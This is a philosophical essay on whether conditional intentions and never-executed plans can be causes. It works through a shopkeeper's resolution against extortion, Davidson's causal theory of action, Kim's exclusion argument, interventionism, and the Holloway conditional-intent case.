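# Intentions, plans and resolutions as causes: can what one would have done make a difference?

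## The question and the terms it needs

People often plan for situations that may never arise. A family agrees on where to meet if the house catches fire, and a government announces how it would respond to an invasion. Such plans raise the same difficulty in the philosophy of action, decision theory and game theory. Most are never carried out because the situations never arise, and it seems to follow that an unused plan had no effect. Yet people also say that the government's announcement kept the peace, and they mean this as a causal claim. The question is whether a plan for a situation that never arose can be a cause and, if so, what it causes and how. The same question arises for the statement that someone would have acted in a certain way.

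Suppose Ada keeps a shop in a town where gangs sell "protection". A man asks for a weekly sum and, if the shopkeeper refuses, comes back to break the windows. Ada resolves to call the police on anyone who demands protection money, whatever the consequences for her. Nobody ever does. After thirty years she sells the shop and retires, her resolution as firm as when she made it. Did her resolution do anything?

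### Sentence, state, content and fact

One possible answer, that what Ada would have done kept her safe, is ambiguous because "what Ada would have done" can refer to a sentence, a state, a content or a fact. An argument that works for one of these may fail for another.

The sentence is what Ada says to a neighbour or thinks to herself: "If anyone asks me for money, I'll call the police." Saying it is an event and can have effects, since the neighbour may repeat it. The state is whatever in Ada's head maintains the resolution from year to year, even while she sleeps. Its content is what she has resolved to do, which is to call the police if someone asks her for money. Her sister may admire that course of action without intending anything herself, so two people can be in different states with the same content. Finally, there is the fact that Ada would have called the police if someone had come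 and asked her for money.

Any of these can easily exist without the others. If Ada is bluffing, she says the sentence without being in the matching state. She may also be in that state, having made the resolution, and tell no one. She may be in it and still be someone who would have paid up as soon as a large man tried to intimidate her, in which case it is not a fact that she would have called the police. Or she may never have thought about the matter but have such a temper that she would have called the police anyway.

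Even Ada's sentence is ambiguous. Ferrero (2009), in *Conditional Intentions*, distinguishes two readings of "I will do this if that happens". The speaker may be stating an intention she has now, with the condition built into what she intends, or predicting that she will form an intention to act if the condition comes about. Ada could mean her words as a prediction, as someone might say "If he mentions my brother, I'll lose my temper". In that case she may not yet have any plan whose effects we could look for.

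### From intention to counterfactual

An intention is a mental state that settles the agent on doing something and normally controls conduct when the time comes. A desire does neither. Ada may badly want to close early on Friday and still be undecided about it. Michael Bratman, the philosopher who has done most to develop this account, treats intentions as parts of larger, partial plans that organise a person's activity over time and with other people (Bratman 1987). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) reports his view that we tend to keep an intention without reconsidering it and use it to work out what else to do.

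Not everyone accepts that an intention is a mental state. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* inspired a rival account, developed by Michael Thompson, on which intending to do something is already being on the way to doing it, however faintly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who intends to read a book tonight if there is nothing on the radio, and notes that it takes some contrivance to name the action this person is now on the way to performing. Ada, a shopkeeper waiting for a demand that does not come, presents the same difficulty. This does not refute the account, but it is a good reason to start by treating Ada's intention as a mental state and asking what that state does.

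A conditional intention is an intention to do something if a stated condition obtains. It differs from a plain intention in what counts as carrying it out. Ferrero imagines a nurse who intends to change a patient's dressing if the patient is still alive tomorrow. If she kills the patient tonight, she makes her intention moot rather than carrying it out. Similarly, when Ada retires without having met an extortionist, she has neither carried out her intention nor failed in it. Ferrero argues that a conditional intention is nevertheless in full force from the moment the agent adopts it, so Ada must already fit her other intentions around it and take whatever steps it requires. Ludwig (2015), in *What are Conditional Intentions?*, similarly describes it as a commitment to a contingency plan about a matter that is still unsettled for the agent and that she can find out about without undue burden.

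A plan is a structured set of intentions, some of them conditional, that guides further reasoning and action. Ada's intention to call the police becomes part of a plan once she joins it to others, such as her intentions to keep the telephone by the till and to send her assistant out of the back door. Such plans have gaps, which the agent fills in as circumstances become clear.

A resolution is an intention formed to stand firm against contrary inclinations the agent expects to have. Ada doesn't need a resolution to open the shop at nine, but she knows she will want to pay when a threatening man is in front of her, so she resolves now to refuse. The words "whatever it costs" are also meant to help her stand firm, but they are seldom literal. Ferrero points out that people who profess to intend something at all costs would usually not give up their lives for it. Ada's real intention probably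 has exceptions she has never spelled out, so it is already not obvious what she would have done.

A policy, which game theorists call a strategy, is a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent might face, including those that never occur. Unlike a plan, it has no gaps. Because a policy is a rule and not a mental state, one can write it down in a table or a computer program. The part of a plan or policy that covers situations that don't arise is off-path. All of Ada's resolution turned out to be off-path.

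A disposition is a property in virtue of which a thing would behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. Fragility is a disposition of glass, for example, because fragile glass would break if struck. Dispositions don't require a rule or a mind. Ada's temper is a disposition, and if her resolution gives her a readiness to call, that readiness is one too.

The last term is "counterfactual", a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. "If the glass had fallen, it would have broken" is a counterfactual, and the glass's fragility is a property that helps make it true. Likewise, "If someone had demanded money, Ada would have called the police" is a statement about Ada, but her resolution and her temper are not statements.

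### Production and dependence

Whether intentions, plans and resolutions can be causes depends partly on what a cause is. Hall argues in *Two Concepts of Causation* that the word covers two different relations. One is production, in which one event helps bring about another. The other is dependence, in which the later event would not have occurred if the earlier one had not.

Hall uses an example from Jonathan Bennett to distinguish dependence from production. Heavy rain in April keeps a forest from burning in May. In June lightning strikes and the forest burns. Without the April rain there would have been no forest left to burn in June, so the June fire depends on the rain. But it sounds absurd to say that the rain started the fire, and Hall explains this by saying that the rain did not produce it. The lightning did, together with the oxygen and the dry wood. On his account, production runs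 through a continuous chain of intermediate events in space and time, and it is transitive, so whatever produces a producer of the fire also produces the fire. Dependence need not have these features, and unlike production it can involve omissions, or failures of events to occur. A gardener's failure to water a plant does not produce the plant's death, but the death depends on it.

This matters for Ada because the effect that people would most like to credit to her resolution is an omission, namely that nobody demanded money. On Hall's view, her resolution cannot have produced that, because there was no event to produce. At most, the absence of demands could have depended on her resolution.

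Some philosophers therefore keep the word "cause" for production and hold that mere dependence is not causal. Strevens, in *Causal Reality*, proposes instead that there is one underlying kind of causal reality, which we talk about at two levels. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, surveys the main theories and finds that none gives a complete analysis of causation in other terms, though several help distinguish useful concepts of cause. Settling how to use the word would still leave open whether things would have gone differently without Ada's resolution, and people who make such resolutions generally care about that.

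### The intervention test

The question needs a more exact form, because imagining her "without her resolution" can involve imagining many other changes too. On the intervention test, X is a cause of Y if changing X alone, from outside, would change Y in some circumstances. For example, the position of a light switch is a cause of whether a lamp is lit, because flipping the switch alone turns the lamp on or off.

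The work is in the word "alone". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out four conditions on a proper intervention, which carry over to the switch as follows:

- The intervention alone must fix the position of the switch, overriding whatever normally moves it.
- It must not reach the lamp by another path, as it would if the person flipping the switch also tripped over the lamp's cord.
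- It must not itself result from something that affects the lamp by another path. An electrician who flips the switch whenever the mains fail would spoil the test.
- It must leave the lamp's other causes, such as the bulb and the current, as they were.

The contrasting case is a barometer. A low needle is correlated with storms because low air pressure causes both. Let *P*(storm | needle low) be the probability of a storm given that someone observes a low needle, and *P*(storm | do(needle low)) the probability given that someone has forced the needle down by hand. The first is higher than the ordinary probability of a storm, but the second is equal to it because moving the needle doesn't affect the weather.

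The phrase "in some circumstances" matters too. Flipping a switch changes nothing when the bulb is missing, but a switch is still the kind of thing that controls lamps. Backup causes are a harder case. Suppose one gunman kills a victim while a second stands ready to shoot if the first does not. The victim would have died even without the first shot, although the first gunman plainly did the killing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy deals with this by combining two interventions. One keeps the second gunman from shooting, as in the actual case, and the other varies whether the first gunman shoots. The victim's death then depends on the first shot.

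Now apply the test to Ada. Let *R* be 1 if she has her resolution and 0 if she does not, let *Y* be some outcome, and let *B* stand for the background circumstances. The effect of the resolution on *Y* in those circumstances is

*Y*(do(*R* = 1), *B*) − *Y*(do(*R* = 0), *B*).

To evaluate it, we imagine that something removes the resolution overnight but leaves in place her temper, her telephone and everything the neighbours already believe about her. The result depends on the outcome *Y*. If *Y* is the number of calls she makes to report extortion, the difference is zero in a town where nobody demands money, because she makes no calls with or without the resolution. The difference may be one in a town where someone does. Resolutions like Ada's can therefore cause calls in general, though hers never caused one. *Y* could also be whether anyone demands money, or how she runs the shop in the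 meantime, but the story so far doesn't determine the difference for either of these outcomes.

Ada's resolution could be like the barometer. Suppose her tough character gave her both a hard stare and the resolution, and gangs avoid shopkeepers with hard stares. Then shopkeepers with such resolutions would receive fewer demands than others, even if the resolutions contributed nothing. The test rules out reasoning that "without the resolution she would have been a timid woman, and they would have come for her", because this changes her character along with her resolution.

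Two counterfactuals are easy to confuse here. The first, used in the test, is that if Ada had lacked her resolution, a given outcome would have been different. The second, about what she would have done, is that if someone had demanded money, she would have called. The second can be true even when the first is false for every outcome anyone cares about.

### Four routes

A plan like Ada's might matter by execution, by forethought, by detection or by mirroring.

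The familiar way for a plan to have effects is execution, in which the situation planned for arises, the agent does what she planned, and the plan is among the causes of her doing it. No demand came, so Ada's plan did not affect her life in this way.

Through forethought, the plan shapes the agent's own thinking before the situation arises, even if it never does. This can affect what the agent actually does. Because Ada means to call the police, she might keep the station's number by the till, decline to set aside cash to pay off gangs, and choose insurance that covers broken windows.

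Other people may also detect the plan. If a gang learns from Ada's face, reputation or talk that she would call, it may leave her alone, provided that the payoffs on both sides make threatening such a person not worth the trouble. This requires some signal of Ada's state to reach the gang, so a resolution that nobody could detect would have no effect in this way, and a convincing bluff might work as well as a real resolution.

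Mirroring requires no such signal. Suppose that the gang owns an exact working model of Ada's mind, built years ago, or that she has a twin who reasons just as she does. The model responds to a simulated extortionist as Ada would respond to a real one in her shop, because both responses depend on the output of the same computation. Decision theorists call this relation subjunctive dependence. But if something had changed Ada's state after the gang built the model, the model would have behaved the same way. By the intervention test, then, her present state looks more like the barometer's needle than the light switch, and the match between Ada and the model may not be causal. Whether she should still take the match into account when she decides what to resolve is a separate question.

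## Can an intention cause an action?

Execution looks like the least controversial of the four routes. If an extortionist had walked into Ada's shop and she had called the police, most people would say that she called because she had resolved to. But according to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, when Donald Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963, many of his contemporaries firmly believed that reasons for action could not be causes of anything. On their view, even if Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude, his decision was not a cause of his kneeling. If they were right, a plan that someone carries out is no more a cause of her conduct than a plan she never uses.

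### Acting because of a reason

Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, treats the reason for an action as a pair of mental states. One is a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, such as wanting to do them or thinking them a duty. The other is a belief that this action is of that kind. A man who exercises may want to lose weight and believe that exercise will help. These make his exercising reasonable, but they don't yet explain it, since he may have both and be exercising only because a friend asked him along. To explain it, we must add that he exercised *because* he had them. Davidson argues that this "because" is mysterious unless it is causal, and that his opponents had offered no other account of it.

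The point is clearest when someone has two reasons for an action. In one of Davidson's examples, a person who is poisoning Charles wants to save him pain and also wants him out of the way. Each want counts in favour of the poisoning, but the poisoner may be acting on only one of them. Davidson adds that the poisoner can be mistaken about which one it is, especially if one is more flattering. If giving a reason only meant showing what could be said for the action, the poisoner would have nothing to be mistaken about. Ada has a temper as well as a resolution, and either might have made her go to the telephone, so the fact that she had the resolution doesn't show that it caused her to go.

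*Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* points out a gap in the argument. To explain why the poisoner acted on one want and not the other, a causal theorist has to add that one was motivationally stronger, and an opponent of causal theories can add that too. But "stronger" is hard to define without appealing to causes. It can't mean "better in the agent's own eyes", because people sometimes act against their own best judgement. Davidson accepts this, and says that the reason with the most causal strength need not be the one the agent considers best. His opponents need a sense of strength that is neither the agent's ranking of reasons nor their causal power.

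### The logical connection argument

A. I. Melden and several other philosophers thought they could show that no intention causes the action it is an intention to perform. Their argument, now known as the logical connection argument, runs as follows:

1. A cause must be logically distinct from its effect.
2. We can say which intention someone has only by saying what it is an intention to do.
3. So an intention is not logically distinct from the action that carries it out.
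4. So an intention does not cause that action.

The argument is somewhat persuasive, because we can describe a spark without mentioning an explosion, but we can't describe Ada's intention to call the police without mentioning calling the police.

Davidson replies that causes and effects are events, whereas logical connections hold between descriptions of them. If *A* caused *B*, then "the cause of *B*" is a correct description of *A*, and "the cause of *B* caused *B*" is true as a matter of logic, but *A* still caused *B*. Similarly, heat causes burns even though calling an injury a burn describes it in terms of its cause.

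Cam (1978), in a thesis on the argument, separates two demands that Melden and others treated as one. The first, from David Hume, is that cause and effect be distinct existences. The second is that we can describe each independently of the other. Only the first is a plausible condition on causes, and intentions meet it. Ada's resolution existed for thirty years without a call to the police, so it can hardly be the same thing as a call.

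One might still worry that "she called because she intended to" is a trivial explanation, like saying that sugar dissolved because it was soluble. Davidson answers that solubility is defined by a single test, whereas a desire also shows in feelings and other actions. Ada's intention, too, might show in something other than the call, such as the telephone number by her till.

Another objection was that a lasting attitude is a state, and only events can be causes. Davidson points out that we often cite states as causes, as when we say a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect. He grants that some event must also have set off the collapse. Melden had challenged causal theorists to find such an event in the mind of a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. Davidson suggests the event is the driver noticing that his turn is coming up.

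H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré raised the difficulty that ordinary causes seem to involve regularities, whereas if one person acts because of a threat, it doesn't follow that the same threat would produce the same action again. Davidson replies with the example of a hurricane, reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times*, that causes a catastrophe, reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody would look for a law connecting events reported on those pages. A law may cover the two events under other descriptions, and we can know that one caused the other without knowing the law. Likewise, the laws that cover human actions may be stated in neurological or physical terms, not in terms of reasons.

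These replies defend reasons in general, but Davidson took longer to settle his view of intentions. In 1963 he held that the phrase "the intention with which James went to church" did not refer to a state or to anything else. By his 1978 essay "Intending", he thought that someone can intend to build a squirrel house and never do anything about it. He regarded this pure intending as the basic notion, which brought him much closer to treating an intention like Ada's as a state that can have effects.

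### Explanation without causes

Anscombe explains intentional action without appeal to causes. On her account, an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it. In her best-known example, a man is moving his arm up and down. Asked why, he can answer that he is pumping water, then that he is filling a house's water supply, and then that he is poisoning the people who live there. Each answer describes the same action as part of something larger, and he can give these answers without observing himself. Anscombe accepts that mental events sometimes cause behaviour, as when someone thinks he sees a face at the window, jumps, and knocks a cup off the table. But if he mentions the face when asked why he knocked the cup off, he is, in her view, giving a cause and not a reason.

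Thompson's version of this account may be the strongest current alternative to Davidson. A cook who is asked why she is breaking eggs may answer that she is making an omelette, without mentioning a desire or an intention. Her answer explains breaking the eggs as part of a larger action already under way. This also suggests an answer to the problem of the two reasons. Relieving Charles's pain and getting rid of Charles are different projects, even if they have so far involved the same movements. Someone engaged in the first project would put the poison away if a doctor arrived with an effective painkiller. So there is a fact about which reason the poisoner is acting on, and we can state it just by saying what he is in the middle of doing.

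Other critics start from the agent's point of view. *Reasons for Action* (2011) argues that Davidson's answer makes it hard to see how the agent's own reasons help explain her action. If someone asked Ada why she was calling the police, she would normally mention the man and his threat rather than a pair of her own mental states.

This describes well how people explain what they are doing, but it is less clear that it conflicts with a causal account. The poisoner's project is evident from the fact that he would put the poison away if the painkiller arrived. Presumably something about him now makes this true, and if we changed that thing alone, he would carry on instead. By the intervention test, it is a cause of what he does next. A follower of Anscombe could reply that this thing is the action in progress and not a separate state of mind, but that reply is still hard to extend to Ada's years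 of waiting. An early edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy described the causal view as dominant, but it also recorded the objection that acting with an intention involves a purposiveness that causes alone cannot capture.

### Deviant causal chains

The best-known problem for causal theories comes from Davidson himself. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and this belief so unnerve him that his grip slackens. They would make letting go reasonable, and they cause him to let go, but he does not do so intentionally.

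Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The deviation can also occur outside the body. In an example from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong proposed that the events must at least roughly follow the agent's practical reasoning. This may rule out the pig case, since the pigs had no place in the gunman's reasoning. It doesn't rule out the climber's case, because his reasoning would have run from loosening his hold to losing the weight, and events followed the same order. Requiring the want and the belief to first cause a further want to loosen his hold doesn't help either, because this further want could unnerve him too. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action if they are to rationalise it.

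A common proposal since then is that the mental state must control the movement in detail. Suppose the climber had decided to let go with his left hand first, or to wait until his partner was above a ledge. If he had then let go intentionally, his movements would have fitted that decision, whereas a nervous slackening of the grip would have been much the same whatever he had decided. So we can test for the right kind of causing by asking whether the movement would have changed to match a different intention. Passing this test may not be sufficient. Imagine a neurologist who reads a paralysed man's intentions from a scanner and chooses each time to stimulate his muscles accordingly. The movements match the intentions perfectly, but it is doubtful whether the paralysed man is performing them.

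Harry Frankfurt preferred to begin an account of action with guidance rather than causal history. A driver whose car is coasting downhill may be satisfied with its speed and direction and do nothing. The car is still moving under his guidance, because he is ready to step in if it starts to drift. He differs from a sleeping driver on the same hill in what he would do if that happened. The example shows that even ordinary, successful action can depend partly on what the agent would do in a situation that doesn't arise. Frankfurt's view is not obviously an alternative to causal theories, however, since the driver's readiness is itself a state that would affect the car if it drifted.

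Deviant chains do not undermine the argument from the two reasons, which was meant to show that a reason must cause an action in order to explain it. The climber example shows only that causing the action is not enough. It also shows that a mental state can have effects other than its execution. If the climber had intended to let go at noon, but the thought of it had made his hands shake at eleven so that he lost his hold, his intention would have caused his partner's death even though he never carried it out.

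### How a state about the future acts now

An intention can cause an action even though it concerns a future event that may never happen. If Ada intends to make a call later, the future call is what her intention is about, but the intention itself is already in her head and can affect what she does. Similarly, a map showing a road that the council never built can cause a driver to end up in a field, even though the road doesn't exist.

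Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes helps to describe how such a state works. A triggering cause sets a process off, and a structuring cause is responsible for the arrangement that lets the trigger have its effect. His example in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* is a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and the programming are the structuring causes. Similarly, a fall in temperature below 68 degrees Fahrenheit triggers a heater only because someone wired the thermostat to it beforehand.

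If a man had demanded money from Ada, his demand would have triggered her call. Her resolution would have been a structuring cause, explaining why the demand led her to call rather than go to the cash drawer. The resolution comes first, then the demand and then the call, so no cause acts backwards in time. A structuring cause can also exist without a trigger ever occurring, like a thermostat in a house that never gets cold.

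This leaves open whether the content of an intention makes a difference to what it causes. When a soprano's high note shatters a glass, the glass would have shattered even if the words she was singing had meant something else. Perhaps Ada's resolution would likewise move her hand through its electrical and chemical properties, and its content would make no difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* describes this as the problem of how the mental can cause what it does "qua mental", or because it is mental.

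Dretske argues that facts about what a state represents can be structuring causes of behaviour, even though biological events trigger it. Suppose a pigeon gets food for pecking at red things. A brain state that indicates red comes to control its pecking because it indicates red. On this account, what the state represents helps explain why the brain is wired as it is. In *The Causal Role(s) of Intentions*, Pacherie uses the same distinction between structuring and triggering causes to show how physical and mental explanations of behaviour might both have a place.

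*Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports a widespread criticism of this account. Dretske explains why a type of state causes a type of movement, but his critics wanted to know how content matters on each particular occasion. His account also fits trained pigeons better than Ada, who made up her mind once, about a situation she had never met, and had no history of rewards for calling the police to connect her resolution to her behaviour.

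An alternative is to apply the intervention test to content. Had Ada resolved to pay, she would probably have paid, and had she resolved to call her brother, she would probably have called him. So what she does varies with what she has resolved, whereas whether the glass breaks doesn't vary with the soprano's words. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* lists as a complication that mental states may depend partly on things outside the agent. Two shopkeepers with exactly similar brains in different towns might each intend to call a local policeman named Price. Their fingers press the same keys although they intend to call different men, so the difference in content affects whom they call but not how their hands move.

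A deeper problem is that nobody could change the content of Ada's resolution without changing her brain, and her brain alone might cause her action.

### The exclusion argument

Kim (2005), in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, turns this suspicion into an argument. It would apply even if experiments on the timing of decisions showed that intentions always come early enough to matter. Let *M* be Ada's intention to pick up the telephone, *P* the state of her brain that underlies it, and *Y* the movement of her hand. The argument then has five premises:

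1. Supervenience: what happens in a person's mental life depends wholly on what happens in her body. Given *P*, Ada must have *M*, and *M* cannot change unless something physical changes.
2. Distinctness: *M* is not identical with *P*. People usually believe this because different brain states could underlie the same intention, and Ada's brain has surely changed in thirty years.
3. Closure: if a physical event has a cause at a given time, it has a physical cause at that time.
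4. Exclusion: if an event has a sufficient cause at a given time, nothing else at that time is also a cause of it, except in cases of overdetermination.
5. No overdetermination: Ada's hand does not move as a result of two separate sufficient causes, in the way that a man might die from two bullets that strike him at once.

It follows that *P* causes *Y* and *M* does not. Strictly, Kim's wording of closure provides only a physical cause, while exclusion needs a sufficient one. In *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*, Baumgartner summarises the argument using a stronger version of closure that provides a sufficient physical cause.

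Kim argues against non-reductive physicalism, the view that the mind depends on the body but is not identical with anything physical. Physicalists who want to keep mental causes can avoid his conclusion by rejecting distinctness. If Ada's intention is a state of her brain, it doesn't compete with that state. Davidson similarly thought that each mental event is also a physical event under another description. His critics ask whether the event moves her hand because of its mental properties or only because of its physical ones, so the same problem arises for properties. A dualist who believes that an immaterial mind moves the body would instead reject closure.

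The argument may prove too much. Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, asks whether it would make all causation above fundamental physics an illusion. If brain states exclude intentions, then perhaps molecules exclude brain states, and so on down. Identifying each level with the one below would avoid this result, but anyone who does this has no reason not to identify intentions with brain states too. Raatikainen (2018), in *Kim on Causation and Mental Causation*, argues that the argument's premises do not fit well with any systematic theory of causation.

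Stephen Yablo rejects the exclusion premise. He imagines a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and pecks at a scarlet patch. The patch's being scarlet was sufficient for the pigeon to peck, but nobody would conclude that its being red was irrelevant. Scarlet is a specific way of being red or, in philosophers' terms, a determinate of the determinable red. In *Mental Causation and the Determination Relation*, Menzies summarises Yablo's proposal as the claim that determinates do not exclude their determinables from causal influence, and that mental properties are related to neural properties as determinables are to determinates, or in a very similar way.

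Yablo also holds that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning roughly that it should include the detail that matters and leave out the rest. Sophie would not have pecked if the patch had not been red, but she would still have pecked if it had been another shade of red. The patch's redness is therefore proportional to her pecking, and "scarlet" adds detail that makes no difference. Similarly, if one neuron in Ada's brain had fired slightly later without altering her intention, she would still have picked up the telephone.

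*Crimson brain, red mind* (2008) objects that neural properties are not related to mental ones as scarlet is to red. For example, determinates of the same determinable should be incompatible, as nothing can be both scarlet and crimson all over, but neural properties are not incompatible in this way. This objection weakens the analogy more than it does the point about proportionality, which needs only the two counterfactuals. But proportionality can't be a strict requirement on causes. If it were, the patch's being scarlet would not have caused Sophie to peck.

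James Woodward, who developed the version of the intervention test that most of this debate uses, also gives up exclusion. In *Intervening in the Exclusion Argument* (2014), he defends an approach that differs in some respects from Peter Menzies and Christian List's. If *P* passes the intervention test as a cause of *Y*, it doesn't follow that *M* fails it. In one of his examples, a monkey's intention to reach causes it to reach. Many patterns of neural firing might underlie that intention. Switching between them while the intention stays the same wouldn't change where the monkey reaches, but changing the intention would.

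Baumgartner argues that the definitions Woodward gave in 2003 imply Kim's conclusion. Under those definitions, an intervention on *M* must not affect *Y* by a path that avoids *M*, and it must be possible to hold the other causes of *Y* fixed. But *M* supervenes on *P*, so we can't change *M* without also changing *P*, which is itself a cause of *Y*. This means no proper intervention on *M* is possible, so by Woodward's definitions *M* does not cause *Y*.

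Weakening the definition so that a candidate cause qualifies whenever an intervention is impossible would not help. Baumgartner notes that Neil Armstrong's step off the lunar module was the first human step on the Moon. Because these are the same event, nobody could intervene on one with respect to the other, and the weakened definition would imply that the step caused itself. Baumgartner's argument also assumes less than Kim's. It requires *Y* to have a physical cause, but not necessarily a sufficient one, and it doesn't depend on ruling out overdetermination.

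In 2015 Woodward revised his account again, in what Blanchard (2023) describes as the most influential response. The revision allows an intervention on a mental state to change the physical state on which it supervenes. Baumgartner had objected that an earlier revision either did not apply to such cases or made causal claims about them meaningless. The debate has since moved to the mathematics behind the intervention test. Stern and Eva (2020), in *Antireductionist Interventionism*, discuss Alexander Gebharter's argument that the theory of causal Bayesian networks, on which interventionists rely, supports Kim.

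Woodward's revision seems reasonable, because the original requirement gives strange results in everyday cases. Suppose a card machine declines a payment because the bill comes to £120 and the customer's limit is £100. Nobody can change the total while keeping every price on the bill the same. But the payment will go through if the total drops to £90, whichever prices come down, and will still be declined if some prices rise and others fall by the same amount. It would be odd to deny that the total made a difference. Kim could reply that a total is nothing more than the prices, so the example supports reduction. But then he and Woodward would agree that Ada's intention can move her hand, and disagree only about whether it is distinct from the state of her brain.

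Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "cause". Kim says he means generation or production, which he considers stronger than counterfactual dependence. Exclusion is plausible for production, since once Ada's neurons have produced the movement, there seems to be nothing left for her intention to produce. It is much less plausible for dependence, because one thing can depend on many others at once. The question about Ada was whether things would have gone differently without her resolution. That question concerns dependence, so exclusion gives little reason to answer no.

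The argument does show that the intervention test needs some care here. Removing Ada's resolution overnight means altering her brain, and there may be many ways to do that. One might leave her undecided about what to do if someone demanded money, while another might leave her determined to pay. If she would behave differently in these two cases, we have to specify which one we mean before we can say what would have happened without her resolution.

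## Plans for cases that never arise

Nobody demanded money from Ada, so her resolution never caused a call to the police. If it had any effects, it had them while she waited, and she must already have been in some state that could have effects. But perhaps a person who says "If anyone asks me for money, I'll call the police" doesn't intend anything yet, and is only ready to form an intention if asked.

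### What is in force before the condition

The philosopher Dorothy Edgington holds a view of this kind about conditional commands. On her account, a father who says "If it rains, bring in the washing" has commanded nothing unless it rains. If intentions worked the same way, Ada would have intended nothing for thirty years.

Ferrero thinks they don't, because Ada must already prepare to call and fit her other intentions around calling. She must also not believe that calling would be impossible if a man asked for money. When a man does walk in, these demands only become more specific, since she now has to reach the telephone, not just own one.

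Ferrero allows that some conditional intentions are "practically idle". Someone who intends to say "bless you" if the next passenger sneezes has nothing to prepare and no other plans to adjust. Ferrero holds that the demands of rationality still apply here but take no effort to meet. However, an agent can be under a demand without responding to it, and if the passenger never sneezes, the intention may well make no difference. So even if Ferrero is right that conditional intentions are in force from the start, we still have to find out whether a particular one had any effects.

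He also describes a state that really is suspended. In an example based on Mozart's *Don Giovanni*, Donna Anna thinks "If Don Giovanni killed my father, I'll kill Don Giovanni", but wants to sleep on it before committing herself. She has suspended her reasoning and does not yet have a conditional intention. Ada might have used the same form of words while she was still making up her mind.

Klass (2009), in *A Conditional Intent to Perform*, explains how an intention can matter before the time to act. Following Bratman, Klass thinks that an intention not only leads to the intended act but also changes other things beforehand, through forethought.

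Klass's main example is Jones, who owns a coffee shop and has agreed to buy the building next door. She intends to go through with it only if she gets a construction loan. She would also pull out if a Starbucks opened across the street. Klass calls the loan a foreground condition, because Jones treats it as an open question when she plans. It is rational for her to prepare for a future without the loan, and she is under less pressure to hire a builder. The absence of a Starbucks is a background condition, because she takes it for granted. Both counterfactuals about Jones are true, but only the one about the loan corresponds to anything in her planning.

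Thinking of a possibility isn't enough to bring it into the foreground. Jones would also break the contract if someone offered her a million dollars to open her dream skydiving school. She may have noticed this about herself, but Klass regards it as practically inert if it has no influence on how she plans or behaves.

Klass and Ferrero disagree about the logic of conditional intentions. In elementary logic, "if *C*, then *A*" is true whenever *C* is false. If the content of Ada's intention were such a conditional, she would have satisfied it by retiring without ever meeting an extortionist. Ferrero objects that carrying out an intention is an achievement, and that never meeting an extortionist took Ada no skill or effort. Klass defends the logicians' reading, at least as an account of how conditional intentions affect deliberation. Their disagreement is therefore mainly about what counts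 as success, and on either view Ada has the same reason to keep a working telephone.

Ada's plan is also what Bratman calls a precautionary plan, because she hopes never to use it. Ferrero's example is Masetto, who intends to beat Don Giovanni if Don Giovanni tries to seduce his fiancée, Zerlina. Masetto would much prefer that Don Giovanni didn't try, and can consistently take steps to prevent it while staying ready to beat him. If Don Giovanni then never tries, the cause may be those steps rather than the plan, just as Ada's hard stare, rather than her plan, might have kept the gangs away.

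Philosophers also dispute what makes an intention conditional. Replying to Ludwig's account of contingency plans, Ferrero argues in *Ludwig on Conditional Actions* for a formal definition over one in terms of reasons for action. Ludwig answers that we should not read an agent's reasons for an intention into its content. One of Klass's examples shows why we need to distinguish conditions from reasons. The food writer Mark Bittman had a policy of eating no animal products before six in the evening. His reasons were his health and the environment. He included the time limit because he wanted a moderate plan he would stick to, not because the hour was a reason for avoiding cheese. Similarly, a man's demand is the condition in Ada's plan, but her reason for calling may be that she wants the gangs out of the town.

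### Holloway v. United States

In 1999 the US Supreme Court decided whether a conditional intention to harm someone counts as an intention to harm them. According to LexPlug's summary of the case, *Holloway v. United States*, François Holloway and an armed accomplice stole three cars. Each time, they followed the car until it parked, then the accomplice threatened to shoot the driver unless he got the keys. The accomplice testified that they had planned to take the cars without hurting anyone, but that he would have used his gun if a driver had given him trouble.

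The federal carjacking statute applied only to people who acted "with the intent to cause death or serious bodily harm". The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States* presents the question as whether someone has this intent if he means to cause such harm only if necessary to steal the car. The Supreme Court decided, seven to two, that he does. As the Federalist Society reports, Justice John Paul Stevens's opinion required the intent to be present "at the moment the defendant demanded or took control over the driver's automobile", so it didn't matter that the defendant's accomplice never fired.

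Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that this is not how people use the word "intent". Someone whose friend is seriously ill wouldn't say "I intend to go to his funeral next week" without adding "if he dies", particularly since they hope he won't. In a separate dissent in *Holloway v. United States*, Thomas (1999) pointed out that the statute doesn't define "intent" and that the federal criminal code, unlike some state codes, has no general provision extending the word to conditional intent. He also doubted that there was a settled tradition of reading it that way.

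These are objections to the majority's reading of a statute. Neither implies that conditional intentions don't exist, and Scalia's funeral example assumes that they do. We can accept that the accomplice had one and still think that Congress should have mentioned conditional intentions if it meant to include them.

The accomplice's intention to shoot helped determine what crime the two men had committed, even though he never acted on it. Yaffe (2004) notes in *Conditional Intent and Mens Rea* that many offences depend partly on intention. Assault with intent to kill, for example, is a much more serious crime than assault. The intention is part of what makes the act that crime, much as a signature is part of what makes a document a contract, so this difference is not a causal effect of the intention. But the accomplice's intention may also have had ordinary effects, since he remembered the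 plan and described it in court, where it could influence the jury.

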